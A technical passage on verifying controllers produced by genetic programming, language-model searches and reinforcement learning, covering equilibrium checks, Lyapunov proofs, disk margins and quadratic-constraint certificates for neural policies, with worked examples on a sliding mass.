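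The last three rows explain the advantage. Koza and colleagues had limited the command to 40 volts, but not how fast it could change or how strongly the controller could respond to high frequencies, and the search used both freedoms. Soltoggio then gave the textbook PID the same freedom by doubling its main tuning parameter, tripling the feedback gain and capping the integral term. This retuned PID beat the evolved controller on every index the search was supposed to minimise. *A Case Study of GP and GAs*, a shorter account by Soltoggio, concludes that the evolved controller does not beat the textbook one as claimed. The retuned PID wins by working the actuator even harder, so the table is not a reason to use it either. Soltoggio considers this kind of control unsuitable for most industrial uses.

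The second derivative is the more serious problem. It amplifies a signal in proportion to $\omega^2$, while at high frequencies the plant attenuates it in proportion to $1/\omega^2$. The loop gain therefore levels off at a constant instead of falling to zero. If that constant is above 1, any delay, however short, makes the loop unstable because its phase lag keeps growing with frequency. Soltoggio had to add a low-pass filter to simulate the controller. Even with the filter, the bandwidth was 3,070 rad/s, and at that frequency a delay of a third of a millisecond adds about 59° of phase lag.

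The same thing happens when an engineer supervises the search more closely. Soltoggio ran a genetic algorithm on the 11 parameters of a filtered PID controller, this time limiting the command's rate of change to 10,000 volts per second. Without sensor noise, the best controller swung the command between +40 and −40 volts as fast as the limit allowed. When Soltoggio added noise to the simulation and continued the search, the cut-off of the derivative filter fell from 1,614 to 90 rad/s and the integral gain from 999 to 12.

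Keane and colleagues had already included the missing quantity in their fitness measure in 2000. The measure adds nothing for a peak sensitivity $M_s$ below 1.5, a small penalty between 1.5 and 2, and a penalty ten times as steep above 2. The evolved PID controller had peak sensitivities between 1.59 and 1.80 on the six plants, on average 85% of those of a respected hand-tuning rule, and still cut the step-response ITAE to 58% of the rule's. On one plant it missed the required noise attenuation of 40 dB by about 5 dB. The fitness measure treated that requirement as a penalty, so the search could accept a shortfall in exchange for a better score elsewhere.

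Koza, Keane and colleagues (2003) state in their patent on the method, *Method and Apparatus for Automatic Synthesis Controllers*, that search techniques "do not find solutions by analysis and proof", so the analysis is left to whoever receives the result.

### Equilibrium, eigenvalues and margins

When the sliding mass is at its target, both states are zero, so the formula gives $u = 0$ and the mass stays there. This check takes seconds, and evolved laws often fail it.

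Near the target the term $x_1^2 x_2$ is negligible, so the linearised law is $u = -x_1 - x_2$. The closed-loop poles solve $s^2 + s + 1 = 0$ and equal $-0.5 \pm 0.87j$. Both real parts are negative, so the loop is stable for small disturbances. The loop transfer function is $L = (s+1)/s^2$. Its gain is 1 at 1.27 rad/s, where the phase margin is 52°. The linearised loop stays stable when its gain is multiplied by any positive factor. The delay margin is 0.71 s, $M_s$ is 1.15 and the disk margin is 0.89, which guarantees a phase margin of at least 48°. The loop would comfortably meet every customary stability requirement.

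In *Generating Robust Control Equations with Genetic Programming* (2000), Shimooka and Fujimoto applied these steps to a batch of evolved laws for a cart with a pole hinged to it. Each law has to swing the pole up from hanging, balance it and bring the cart to a target position. The search could build laws from the pole's angle and angular velocity, the cart's velocity and its distance from the target, constants, the four arithmetic operations, sine and cosine. Thirty runs produced thirty laws, twelve of which swung the pole up and kept it there. Six of the twelve apply a nonzero force at the target state, so the cart can't come to rest there. Of the other six, five have only eigenvalues with negative real parts when linearised at the target. The last one can't be linearised there because it contains a protected division whose denominator is zero at the target.

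One of the two laws that Shimooka and Fujimoto rated most robust is

$$F = 5\dot\theta + \sin\dot\theta + \dot x + \theta(\theta - 3.03) + 25.15\sin\theta - 0.25\sin(\theta d) + 0.33\,d,$$

where $\theta$ is the pole's angle from upright and $d$ the cart's distance from the target. Near the target it reduces to $F \approx 22.1\,\theta + 6\,\dot\theta + \dot x + 0.33\,d$, an ordinary linear balancing law. The full formula contains a trap that the linear one does not. After one complete turn the pole is upright again, but $\theta$ is now $2\pi$, and the term $\theta(\theta - 3.03)$ pushes the cart with 20 newtons. Unless the software resets the angle after each turn, the law can balance the pole in one upright position and not in the next.

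Their other top-rated law divides by $\cos(2\cos\theta)$, which is zero when the pole is 38° or 142° from upright, and the pole passes both angles on its way up. The law takes the sine of the quotient, so the force stays finite, but when the cart is away from its target, the force can oscillate faster and faster as the pole nears these angles. An eigenvalue calculation at $\theta = 0$ cannot detect these oscillations.

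Shimooka and Fujimoto also varied the masses and the pole length in simulation. The law printed above still completed its task with a cart between 94% and 101% of the nominal mass. They call this robust enough for real use, which is hard to accept when a cart 2% too heavy falls outside that range. In the linear calculation, by contrast, all eigenvalues at the upright position still have negative real parts with a cart 50% heavier than nominal. The swing-up is the fragile part, and stability margins at the upright position don't measure its robustness.

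An eigenvalue check also covers only one plant at a time. In *Automatic Design of Robust Optimal Controller for Interval Plants Using Genetic Programming*, Chen and Lu object that Koza and colleagues checked their evolved controllers for uncertain plants on only two boundary plants, and that no theorem extends the result to the plants in between. Chen and Lu instead use Kharitonov's theorem, which states that if each coefficient of a polynomial can lie anywhere in its own interval, all the polynomials in the family are stable exactly when four particular ones are. For closed loops, an extension of the theorem reduces the check to 16 plants if the controller is first-order, and to 32 one-parameter sets of plants if it is higher-order.

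The theorem treats the coefficients as independent, which can make it too strict. With a purely integral controller $k/s$, the two-lag plant has the closed-loop polynomial $\tau^2 s^3 + 2\tau s^2 + s + kK$. For the stated ranges of $K$ and $\tau$, the loop is stable whenever $k$ is below 1. Kharitonov's test accepts only values below 0.5, because it allows for $\tau^2 = 1$ together with $2\tau = 1$, which no single value of $\tau$ can satisfy. A controller that passes the test is still proven to stabilize every plant in the family.

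### From one point to a region

The eigenvalues of the sliding mass prove that some neighbourhood of the target is safe without giving its size. A Lyapunov function can. The obvious candidate is $V = (x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$, the energy of a mass on a spring, and its rate of change along the motion is

$$\dot V = x_1 x_2 + x_2(-x_1 - x_2 + x_1^2 x_2) = -x_2^2\,(1 - x_1^2).$$

This is never positive as long as $|x_1| < 1$. It is zero when $x_2 = 0$, so $V$ can momentarily stop decreasing, but if the mass is at rest away from the target, the command $-x_1$ immediately sets it moving again. By LaSalle's invariance principle, the mass therefore settles at the target. The largest level set of $V$ that fits between $x_1 = -1$ and $x_1 = 1$ is the unit disc, $x_1^2 + x_2^2 < 1$, so every start inside it is safe. The largest command anywhere in the disc is about 1.17, so the proof also holds for an actuator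 limited to 1.2 units.

The proof covers only the disc, and the loop does fail further out. Started at rest from $x_1 = 3$, the mass overshoots the target, speeds up on the other side and, in the model, runs off to infinity in a little over a second. The closed loop is the Van der Pol oscillator, a classic model of an electrical oscillator, with time running backwards. In forward time, the oscillator approaches one closed orbit from every start except its rest point, and that orbit reaches $x_1 \approx \pm 2.01$. With time reversed, motions that start inside the orbit converge to the target, and those that start outside it grow without limit. The orbit is therefore the exact boundary of the region of attraction.

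A search might well keep such a law. The term $x_1^2 x_2$ reduces the damping, so the mass reaches the target sooner than it would under $u = -x_1 - x_2$. If every simulated run started at rest within 2 units of the target, the search would find a faster controller and no failures. The linear law is safe from every starting point, but it scores worse.

A better Lyapunov function certifies more of the region. The standard way to get one is the Lyapunov equation

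$$A^\top P + P A = -Q,$$

where $A$ is the matrix of the linearised loop, $Q$ is a positive definite matrix that the engineer chooses and $P$ is the unknown. A positive definite $P$ exists exactly when the linearised loop is stable, and $V = x^\top P x$ is then a Lyapunov function near the target. For the sliding mass and $Q$ equal to the identity matrix, the result is $V = 1.5x_1^2 + x_1 x_2 + x_2^2$. Its rate of change is negative at every state with $V$ below 2.30 except the target itself. This ellipse has about twice the area of the unit disc and reaches to $|x_1| = 1.36$.

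The Lyapunov equation takes little enough computation to solve for every candidate during a search. In grammatical evolution, a variant of genetic programming in which a written grammar determines what formulas the search can build, the result can form part of each candidate's score. If the equation has no positive definite solution $P$, the candidate's linearised system is not asymptotically stable at the target. Otherwise, $P$ provides a first Lyapunov function.

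If a hand calculation doesn't work, the engineer can turn to sum-of-squares programming. A polynomial that is a sum of squares of other polynomials can't be negative, and a computer can search for such a decomposition efficiently. For the unit disc, the decomposition is short enough to print:

$$-\dot V = x_2^2\,(1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2) + (x_2^2)^2.$$

Inside the disc the bracket is positive and multiplied by a square, so the right-hand side can't be negative. Anyone can check the identity by multiplying it out, no matter how the computer found it. The method needs polynomials, so an evolved law with sines, divisions or branches has to be rewritten first. It can also fail to prove a true inequality, because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares.

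The third option is to use a satisfiability solver to search the region for a state where $V$ does not fall. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the condition holds throughout the region. If it returns a state, this $V$ fails there, though the loop itself may be fine. Close to the target, both $V$ and its rate of change approach zero, and solvers that work with a numerical tolerance tend to stop without an answer. Engineers usually exclude a small ball around the target from the search and cover it with the linear analysis.

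In *Formal controller synthesis via genetic programming* (2017), Verdier and Mazo evolve the controller's formulas together with a Lyapunov-type function, and a solver checks whether the pair meets the required conditions. The resulting controller comes with a certificate, unlike those of Koza and of Shimooka and Fujimoto.

### Laws made of branches

Many evolved laws, and nearly all those written by language models, contain "if" statements. Each branch is a mode, a control law of its own, and the conditions decide which mode is active. Checking every mode separately isn't enough, as another law for the sliding mass shows:

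$$u = \begin{cases} -4x_1 - 0.1x_2 & \text{if } x_1 x_2 < 0 \text{ (moving towards the target)} \\ -x_1 - 0.1x_2 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each mode alone is a spring with a little damping, and its eigenvalues have a real part of −0.05. But under the control law, a stiff spring pulls the mass toward the center and a soft one resists it on the way out. A mass released from rest at distance 1 reaches 1.78 on the other side, and each later swing grows by the same factor.

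The engineer therefore also has to prove that the system remains stable as the controller switches between modes. The simplest proof uses a single Lyapunov function that decreases in every mode. If there isn't one, each mode can have its own, provided that the function's value each time the system enters the mode is lower than at the previous entry to that mode. The engineer also has to check the target state, since it may lie on the boundary between two modes, where rounding errors and noise determine which control law applies.

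The evolved lander program by Guo and colleagues is built this way. The simplified version they print has three modes and fires the main engine when the descent is faster than 1.0 at high altitude, 0.5 at middle altitude and 0.2 at low altitude. A proof of a soft landing would have to show that, for every speed and tilt at which the craft can enter an altitude band, the engine can slow it to that band's threshold before it leaves the band.

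The order of the rules also matters. The braking rule comes first in every mode, and the program can fire only one engine at a time, so it does not correct the craft's tilt while the craft is falling too fast. If the craft were upside down and falling fast, the main engine would push it towards the ground, the braking rule would stay active and the tilt rules would never run. The full program adds cases for rotation and leg contact, which may or may not cover this. A test landing would reveal the fault only if the craft happened to tumble. A reader can spot the possible fault in a minute from the rules, but must analyse the craft's dynamics to find out whether it can ever reach such a state.

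A readable design can also contain unreadable parts. In most of the tasks in *LEMCA*, the language model writes the modes and the switching rules, but reinforcement learning trains a neural network to control each mode. The printed switching rules rely on information that the running controller may not have, so further networks learn to imitate the rules from sensor readings. Verifying the printed rules would not verify the networks that run in their place. The navigation task is an exception, because its rules work directly on the radar readings and a conventional planner does the steering. The search cut the sensing and computing load about tenfold on that task. The evidence for each design comes from 1,000 simulated runs.

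### What language-model searches have verified so far

Guo and colleagues compared three ways of prompting GPT-4o to improve its landing programs. With about 45 calls to the model, the two simpler methods reached average rewards of 9 and 6, while the third, which also showed the model how earlier programs had failed, reached 67. A longer search of about 200 calls with the third method produced the 59-line program. They report the spread over five runs for the short searches but not for the long one, so its average reward of 144 may be partly due to luck. They trained the neural baseline with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using default settings and about the same number of simulated steps.

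The success rates, 70% for the program and 60% for the network, count only landings with a reward of at least 200, which is a narrower standard than landing safely. If the program reached 200 in 70% of landings and still averaged only 144, the other 30% averaged at most 12 points, and a crash alone subtracts 100 points. The network averaged 214 ± 27. If the ±27 is the spread between landings, many of the network's "failures" missed 200 by a little and may have been safe. For a safety case, a controller that sometimes lands inefficiently is preferable to one that sometimes crashes, so these success rates are no reason to prefer the program.

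Guo and colleagues call the program formally verifiable, but they report neither a Lyapunov function nor a solver run for it.

Siboni and colleagues went further and used the solver Z3 to prove that their steel-rolling programs meet three safety requirements. The proofs mainly confirm that every program picks from the list of permitted reductions that the simulator provides at each step. No reduction on the list exceeds the mill's limit, 70% of the current thickness or the thickness still to remove, so a program that picks from it can't press the slab too thin.

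The requirements about behaviour were harder to verify. To test whether smaller steel grains always lead to a longer wait between passes, the audit tool translates each program twice, gives the two copies different grain sizes but otherwise identical values, and uses Z3 to search for a case that breaks the rule. This worked for 98 of the 174 programs. The tool found 45 proofs and 2 counterexamples for the rule that a higher rolling force must never lead to a higher speed. It could prove nothing about the rule that a thicker slab should get a larger reduction, because every program derives its reduction from the list in a way the translator can't handle.

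The best program breaks that third rule, although it passed every test. With a target of 5 mm, it removes 2.0 mm from a 7.00 mm slab but only 0.7 mm from a 7.05 mm slab. The jump occurs at the boundary between two branches.

These proofs cover only what the program commands in a single step, not the closed-loop response of the mill and the steel. Over 81 simulated jobs, the best program exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, while the simple hand-written rule exceeded them 4 times. Force and torque arise in the rolling process, so a proof about commands can't bound them without a model of that process.

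Siboni and colleagues did not compare their programs with a neural policy, arguing that the sample budgets would differ and that their audit doesn't apply to networks. Their study therefore can't show whether readable code performs worse. Explicit code was quick to check, since the audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per program.

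## Measuring the stability margins of a neural policy

A loop has a transfer function only if it is linear, which means that doubling an input doubles the response. A neural policy does not behave this way. Take a network of two neurons that controls the sliding mass used earlier, where $x_1$ is the distance from the target and $x_2$ the velocity:

$$u = -2\tanh(x_1/2) - \tanh(x_2).$$

The function tanh is approximately equal to its input near zero and levels off at −1 and +1. If the position follows a very small sine wave, the first term produces a wave of the same size, a gain of 1. When the position swings by 2 units to either side, the gain at that frequency is 0.81. At 20 units it is 0.13, because the term never exceeds 2. The gain depends on the size of the motion, so no single $L(j\omega)$ describes the loop.

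An engineer can get a stability margin for a neural policy by linearising the policy, measuring the margin in simulation, or proving a margin for a family of control loops that includes the real one.

### Linearising at each operating point

For small motions around a steady condition, the policy acts like a linear law whose gains are the policy's slopes there. In the example, both slopes are −1 when the mass is at rest on its target, so $u \approx -x_1 - x_2$. The evolved law for the same mass reduces to the same formula, so the neural policy has the same linear margins: a phase margin of 52°, a delay margin of 0.71 s and a disk margin of 0.89.

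For a larger network, software computes the slopes by automatic differentiation, the routine that also supplies the gradients for training. Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018), in *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, applied it to networks trained to imitate the optimal control of a simulated quadcopter. The matrix of the linearised loop is a sum $A_s + A_N$, where $A_s$ holds the plant's own dynamics and $A_N$ the feedback through the network. If the commands act on measurements that are $\tau$ seconds old, the poles $\lambda$ solve

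$$\det\left(A_s + A_N e^{-\lambda\tau} - \lambda I\right) = 0.$$

The engineer increases $\tau$ until a pole reaches the imaginary axis. For the sliding mass, the equation is $\lambda^2 + (\lambda + 1)e^{-\lambda\tau} = 0$, and a pole reaches $1.27j$ when $\tau = 0.71$ s, matching the delay margin above.

The policy also has to hold the plant still at the target, and a policy trained by imitation can fail to do this. The optimal flights in the training data all end at the target but with different final commands, so the network learns roughly their average. Izzo and colleagues replaced these final commands with the one that keeps the quadcopter hovering. They also note that training is partly random, so a second run on the same data can produce a control loop with different properties. The engineer therefore has to recompute the margins after every retraining.

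Checking the margins only at the target can miss a fragile operating point. If the target moves at a steady speed and the policy reads the mass's own speed rather than its speed relative to the target, the mass follows at a fixed distance behind the target, where the policy's two terms cancel.

| Speed of the target | Gains on $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Phase margin | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 52° | 0.71 s |
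| 1 | 0.85 and 0.42 | 26° | 0.46 s |
| 2 | 0.77 and 0.07 | 4.6° | 0.09 s |

At speed 2 the second tanh has almost levelled off, so a little extra speed produces hardly any extra braking.

Linear margins also don't cover large motions. In the earlier case of a target at rest, small disturbances die out when commands arrive 0.65 s late, which is within the delay margin of 0.71 s. For larger swings, an engineer can approximate each tanh by its gain for a sine wave of that size, called its describing function. By this estimate, a delay of about 0.6 s can sustain a swing of three units to either side. At 0.65 s, a swing that large grows until the mass oscillates by about five units without settling.

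The most common activation function, ReLU, causes a different problem. It outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. In a ReLU network without constant offsets, every neuron is at this kink when the plant is at its target. For example, the law $u = -\max(x_1, 0) + \max(-x_1, 0)$ equals $-x_1$ everywhere, but common software assigns a slope of 0 to a ReLU at zero and would report a gain of 0. Around the target, such a network generally applies several linear laws, each in a different wedge of states. Switching between them can be unstable even if each law is stable, as with the two-spring law in the previous section. Izzo and colleagues avoided the problem by using softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, which had trained about as well on the same quadcopter model.

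### Adding gain or delay in simulation

An engineer can measure stability margins in simulation without computing slopes, by changing the loop until it fails and recording the size of the change. Shin, He and Tsourdos (2019), in *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design*, used this method on a missile-type airframe that is unstable without feedback. They kept a standard autopilot structure with three feedback loops and trained a network to set the autopilot's four gains from the angle of attack, Mach number and height.

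To find the gain margin, they multiplied the actuator command by a factor $k$ and raised $k$ until the loop became unstable. To find the phase margin, they delayed the command, increased the delay $\Delta t$ until the loop became unstable, and measured the frequency $f$ of the oscillation in cycles per second. A delay of $\Delta t$ shifts a wave of that frequency by $360 f \Delta t$ degrees, which they took as the phase margin. For the linearised sliding mass, this method gives $360 \times 0.2025 \times 0.711 \approx 52°$, the same as the exact calculation.

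Shin and colleagues found gain margins above 6 dB and phase margins above 45° at altitudes of 6, 8 and 10 km, which meets the usual requirement. They trained the network for altitudes up to 14 km, and reported similar results at other points but did not show them.

Their test only raises the gain, but an airframe that needs feedback to stay stable can also fail when the gain falls. In a separate experiment, they randomly varied the aerodynamic coefficients by up to ±40%. The autopilot still tracked its commands, which is some evidence that it also tolerates reduced gain. They changed gain and delay one at a time, so the result is not a disk margin. An engineer could approximate one by simulating many combinations of the two.

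A simulated margin also depends on how each run starts and how long it lasts. For the sliding mass with a fixed target, starting with a gentle push would give a delay margin of 0.71 s, and starting with a hard push would give about 0.6 s. An oscillation that grows slowly can look stable in a short run. The lowest value found is an upper limit on the true margin over all motions, since an untested start may fail at a smaller delay.

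### Enclosing each activation in a sector

A proof has to cover all motions at once, and for that it needs a description of tanh that is easier to handle than tanh itself. The graph of $w = \tanh(v)$ lies between the lines $w = 0$ and $w = v$. Engineers call this region the sector [0, 1], and one inequality expresses it:

$$w\,(v - w) \ge 0.$$

ReLU also satisfies this inequality. An inequality of this type is called a quadratic constraint, or an integral quadratic constraint if it holds only for the total accumulated over time and not necessarily at each instant. The proof then requires an energy function $V$ that decreases for every $w$ the constraints allow. Any such $V$ also decreases for the real network.

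For the sliding mass the full sector is too wide. It includes $w = 0$, which amounts to switching the controller off, and a mass without a controller doesn't return to its target. A narrower sector works over a limited range of states. As long as $x_1$ and $x_2$ both stay between −2 and 2, the policy's command equals $-k_1 x_1 - k_2 x_2$ for some $k_1$ between 0.76 and 1 and some $k_2$ between 0.48 and 1, both of which may change from moment to moment. The function

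$$V = x_1^2 + \tfrac12 x_1 x_2 + x_2^2$$

falls for the four extreme pairs of gains. Its rate of change depends linearly on $k_1$ and $k_2$, so it falls for all pairs in between as well. The set $V < 3.75$ lies inside the allowed range, so the mass returns from every start in that set.

The same calculation proves a gain margin of about −1.8 dB and +5.5 dB for every initial state in the set. $V$ still decreases when the command is multiplied by any factor between 0.81 and 1.88, even if the factor varies with time.

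The loop is much more robust to a constant change in gain than the proof shows. For any constant positive factor $f$, the function $4f\ln\cosh(x_1/2) + x_2^2/2$ changes at the rate $-f x_2\tanh x_2$, which is never positive, and the mass returns from every starting state. The sector argument can't prove this because it has to hold for every function in the sector, not just tanh.

With more neurons, we search for $V$ by computer. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) gives each neuron its own lower and upper slope and its own weight in the proof. For a fixed controller and a fixed rate of decay, the conditions on $V$ and the weights form a linear matrix inequality, which standard solvers handle reliably. If the controller is also unknown, the problem is no longer convex and a solver can get stuck on a poor answer.

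### A certified disk margin

The 2024 method of Junnarkar and colleagues uses these constraints to prove a disk margin for a neural policy. It starts with the errors the loop must tolerate. The disk margin multiplies the command by $(1 + \delta/2)/(1 - \delta/2)$, and the same change can be written as a small feedback loop at the plant's input. If $\tilde u$ is the network's command and $u$ the one that reaches the plant, then

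$$v_p = \tilde u + \tfrac12 w_p, \qquad w_p = \Delta(v_p), \qquad u = \tilde u + w_p.$$

If $\Delta$ multiplies by $\delta$, solving these equations gives back the original factor. The proof allows $\Delta$ to be any operation, even a nonlinear or time-varying one, as long as the size of its output over time stays below $\alpha$ times the size of its input. This bound is an integral quadratic constraint on $w_p$. Covering every such $\Delta$ is more demanding than the classical disk margin, so a network could have the classical margin and still fail the test.

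Next, Junnarkar and colleagues separate the network into a linear system and a list of activations. They stack the inputs of all neurons in one vector $v_k$ and the outputs in another, $w_k$. The linear part takes the measurements, $w_k$ and any internal memory, and computes $v_k$ and the command. The activations compute $w_k = \phi(v_k)$. An ordinary layered network fits this form because each layer's input is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Junnarkar and colleagues leave out constant offsets so that the network cannot shift the target state.

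The closed loop now consists of one linear system with state $x$, which contains the plant and the network's memory, and one collection of unknown or nonlinear blocks with inputs $v$ and outputs $w$:

$$\dot x = Ax + Bw, \qquad v = Cx + Dw.$$

The matrix $M$ combines the constraint on $\Delta$ with the sector [0, 1] for every activation, so that the total of $(v, w)^\top M\,(v, w)$ over time is never negative. The loop has the required margin if there are a positive definite matrix $X$ and nonnegative weights inside $M$ for which

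$$\begin{bmatrix} A^\top X + XA & XB \\ B^\top X & 0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} C & D \\ 0 & I \end{bmatrix}^\top M \begin{bmatrix} C & D \\ 0 & I \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0.$$

The sign $\preceq 0$ means that the matrix, multiplied on both sides by any vector, never gives a positive number. Multiplying on both sides by the vector $(x, w)$ turns the first term into the rate of change of $V = x^\top X x$ and the second into the constraint expression. Their sum is at most zero and the constraint expression has a nonnegative total over time, so $V$ can never end up above its starting value. To show that the state also returns to the target, the inequality has to hold strictly. Repeating the test with larger and smaller $\alpha$ finds the largest margin it can prove.

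Because the sector includes $w = 0$, the inequality must hold even if every activation outputs zero. The linear part of the controller must therefore provide the whole margin. A network without a direct linear path from measurements to commands, such as the two-neuron policy, can't pass this test on a plant that needs feedback.

During training, the controller's weights also change, and their products with $X$ in the inequality make the problem nonconvex. A change of variables from earlier work removes most of these products. After each reinforcement learning step, the algorithm tests the new weights and keeps them if it finds a certificate. Otherwise it translates them into the new variables, finds the nearest point that satisfies the inequality, and takes the certificate from that point. It then changes the original weights as little as possible to make them satisfy the inequality with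 that certificate.

In the flexible-rod experiment, Junnarkar and colleagues required an $\alpha$ of 0.353, about half the usual margin. They do not report the largest margin they could have proved for the trained network.

The certified network scored about 2,250 points and the linear controller with the same margin about 1,500, but the difference is hard to interpret. At each of 2,000 steps, the reward gives up to one point for keeping the cart and rod near rest and up to one point for using little force. A controller that never pushes the cart would therefore score at least 2,000 points, more than the certified linear controller, even though it would fail the margin requirement because the modelled cart would drift away after a disturbance. The experiment does show that neurons can improve the score at the same guaranteed margin, but the score depends as much on using little force as on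 controlling the cart and rod well.

The proof also uses a rigid model, although the rod is flexible. With steel's usual stiffness of 200 GPa, the printed dimensions give a bending resonance at about 240 rad/s. At that frequency, the rod's tip, which the sensor measures, moves roughly thirty times as much as the rigid model predicts, while the certified disk allows a gain factor of only 1.43. The loop gain is probably too small there for the error to do harm, but showing this would take a separate calculation on the flexible model.

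*Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains the network in two stages. The first uses only a penalty for violating the Lyapunov condition at sampled states, and the second moves the network into the certified set and refines it there. The method is mainly for observers, which estimate a plant's state from its measurements, but an appendix extends it to controllers.

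### Tighter tests

The sector [0, 1] permits many functions that look nothing like the network's activation, and much recent work tries to exclude them. For a ReLU with input $v$ and output $w$, the conditions $w \ge 0$, $w \ge v$ and $w(w - v) = 0$ describe the output exactly. The product of two nonnegative quantities is nonnegative, so multiplying $w$ at one moment by $w - v$ at another gives a further valid constraint, which the sector does not contain. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, use such products across successive time steps. They prove that their constraints include all those of the Zames–Falb type, a standard tool for functions with slopes between 0 and 1. In their numerical examples, the proved margins were larger, sometimes much larger. The theory covers only a linear system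 with a single ReLU. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026) extends constraints across time to several ReLUs and reports tighter bounds on one simple recurrent network. Neither result has yet been shown on a controller of practical size.

Sum-of-squares programming can use the three facts about ReLU directly, because they are polynomial. *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025) applies it to a two-wheeled inverted pendulum and contrasts it with quadratic constraints, whose certificates hold for a large set of networks at once. According to the paper, the sum-of-squares method can handle networks with hundreds of neurons. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) extends the method to recurrent networks and to smooth activations, which it replaces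 with similar functions that polynomials can describe. A proof that uses these replacements applies exactly only to a network that runs with them. To obtain a gain margin, the engineer can add the gain factor to the problem as a variable with fixed limits.

Another approach is to use quadratic constraints only for the plant's uncertainty, not for the network. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) describe that uncertainty as they did in 2024, but analyze the network and the known part of the plant with the verifier α,β-CROWN. The verifier computes guaranteed bounds on a function over a box of inputs and splits the box where the bounds are too loose (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). The regions certified this way were up to 78 times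 larger than those from a matrix inequality. This robustness result holds only inside a bounded region of states, whereas a disk margin for a linear loop has no such limit.

For very deep networks, the size of the matrix inequality is an obstacle because it grows with the number of neurons. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes small-gain tests, which use only an estimate of how strongly the whole network can amplify a change in its input. The size of these tests need not depend on the network's depth. But an amplification bound contains no phase information, so they usually give weaker guarantees than tests that use a sector bound for each neuron.

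### Learning only the gains

The difficulty shrinks if the network only adjusts the gains of a conventional control law. With the gains held fixed, the loop around an operating point is linear and has ordinary stability margins, and the engineer can limit the adjustments to keep those margins adequate. For the sliding mass with $u = -k_1 x_1 - k_2 x_2$, suppose the network may change each gain by up to 10% from its nominal value of 1. The worst combination, $k_1 = 1.1$ and $k_2 = 0.9$, still has a phase margin of 46°. With a 25% limit, the worst-case margin is 37°.

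*Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (Gaudet, 2026) compares this arrangement with a full neural policy. To succeed, an interceptor must come within 25 cm of an evading target. With moderate aerodynamic errors and slight distortion of the seeker's view, a conventional three-loop autopilot succeeded in 70% of 5,000 simulated engagements, the same autopilot with learned gain adjustments in 80%, and the full neural policy in 95%. All three reached 100% in ideal conditions. Against a weaving motion that wasn't part of the training, the adjusted autopilot did slightly worse than the conventional one (54% against 58%), while the full policy reached 92%.

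Gaudet proposes certifying the adjusted autopilot with linear margins by limiting how far the network can move the gains, but does not report results with such a limit. The 80% may therefore be too high for a version that could pass certification. He also warns that a loop can pass every linear check at a flight condition and still be unstable there if the aerodynamics are strongly nonlinear, so all three designs still need extensive random simulation.

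Margins calculated with fixed gains are valid only if the gains change slowly compared with the loop. The two-neuron policy can also be written as a law with adjustable gains $k_1 = 2\tanh(x_1/2)/x_1$ and $k_2 = \tanh(x_2)/x_2$. When the target moves at speed 2, these gains are 0.92 and 0.48. Fixing them gives a phase margin of 28°, but the true linearised margin is 4.6°, because the gains fall as the speed rises and cancel most of the extra braking. The network of Shin and colleagues takes the angle of attack as an input, and this angle changes as fast as the motion the network helps to control. In such a design, the engineer has to linearise the gain adjustment along with the rest of the loop.

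Abruptly switching between sets of gains can destabilise the system even if each set has a good margin. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Safe Gain Scheduling in Nonlinear Quadrotor Control* (2026) lets the learning algorithm choose only from a table of stabilising gains and holds each choice for a minimum number of time steps. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) builds a table in which all the controllers share one Lyapunov function. Any sequence of choices, however fast, then keeps the aircraft inside a prescribed set of states, so the engineer does not have to verify the network that makes the choices. This guarantee holds for the nominal model, and the evidence beyond it comes from simulations with more realistic physics.

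## Proving a neural policy stable or safe over a whole region

A linear margin describes small motions around one operating point. To use a neural policy across a whole operating region, an engineer has to check both stability and safety for every state in it. The loop is stable if it returns to its target from every start in the region, which a Lyapunov function can prove. It is safe if no motion from a permitted start can reach a forbidden set, such as the edge of a road. Reachability analysis calculates all the states a loop can reach.

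### A proof by hand

For a small network, an engineer can sometimes answer both questions on paper. The two-neuron policy for the sliding mass is

$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = u = -2\tanh(x_1/2) - \tanh(x_2).$$

Take the function used earlier for constant changes in gain, with a gain factor of 1:

$$V = 4\ln\cosh(x_1/2) + \tfrac12 x_2^2.$$

The first term is the energy stored in a spring that pulls with force $2\tanh(x_1/2)$, and the second is the energy of motion. $V$ is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and grows without limit in every direction. The slope of the first term with respect to $x_1$ is $2\tanh(x_1/2)$, so along any motion

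$$\dot V = 2\tanh(x_1/2)\,x_2 + x_2\bigl(-2\tanh(x_1/2) - \tanh(x_2)\bigr) = -x_2\tanh(x_2).$$

Since $\tanh(x_2)$ always has the same sign as $x_2$, $V$ never increases. As with the evolved law, the mass can't stay at rest away from the target, so by LaSalle's principle it settles at the target, this time from every starting state. The command never exceeds 3 units in size, so the proof still holds for an actuator that can deliver 3 units.

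The same function can also prove safety. Suppose the mass must never get 5 units away from its target. Every state at that distance has $V \geq 4\ln\cosh(2.5) = 7.25$. Because $V$ can't rise, a motion that starts closer in with $V$ below 7.25 can never get there. For example, a mass that passes the target at any speed up to 3.8 units per second will always stay within 5 units of it.

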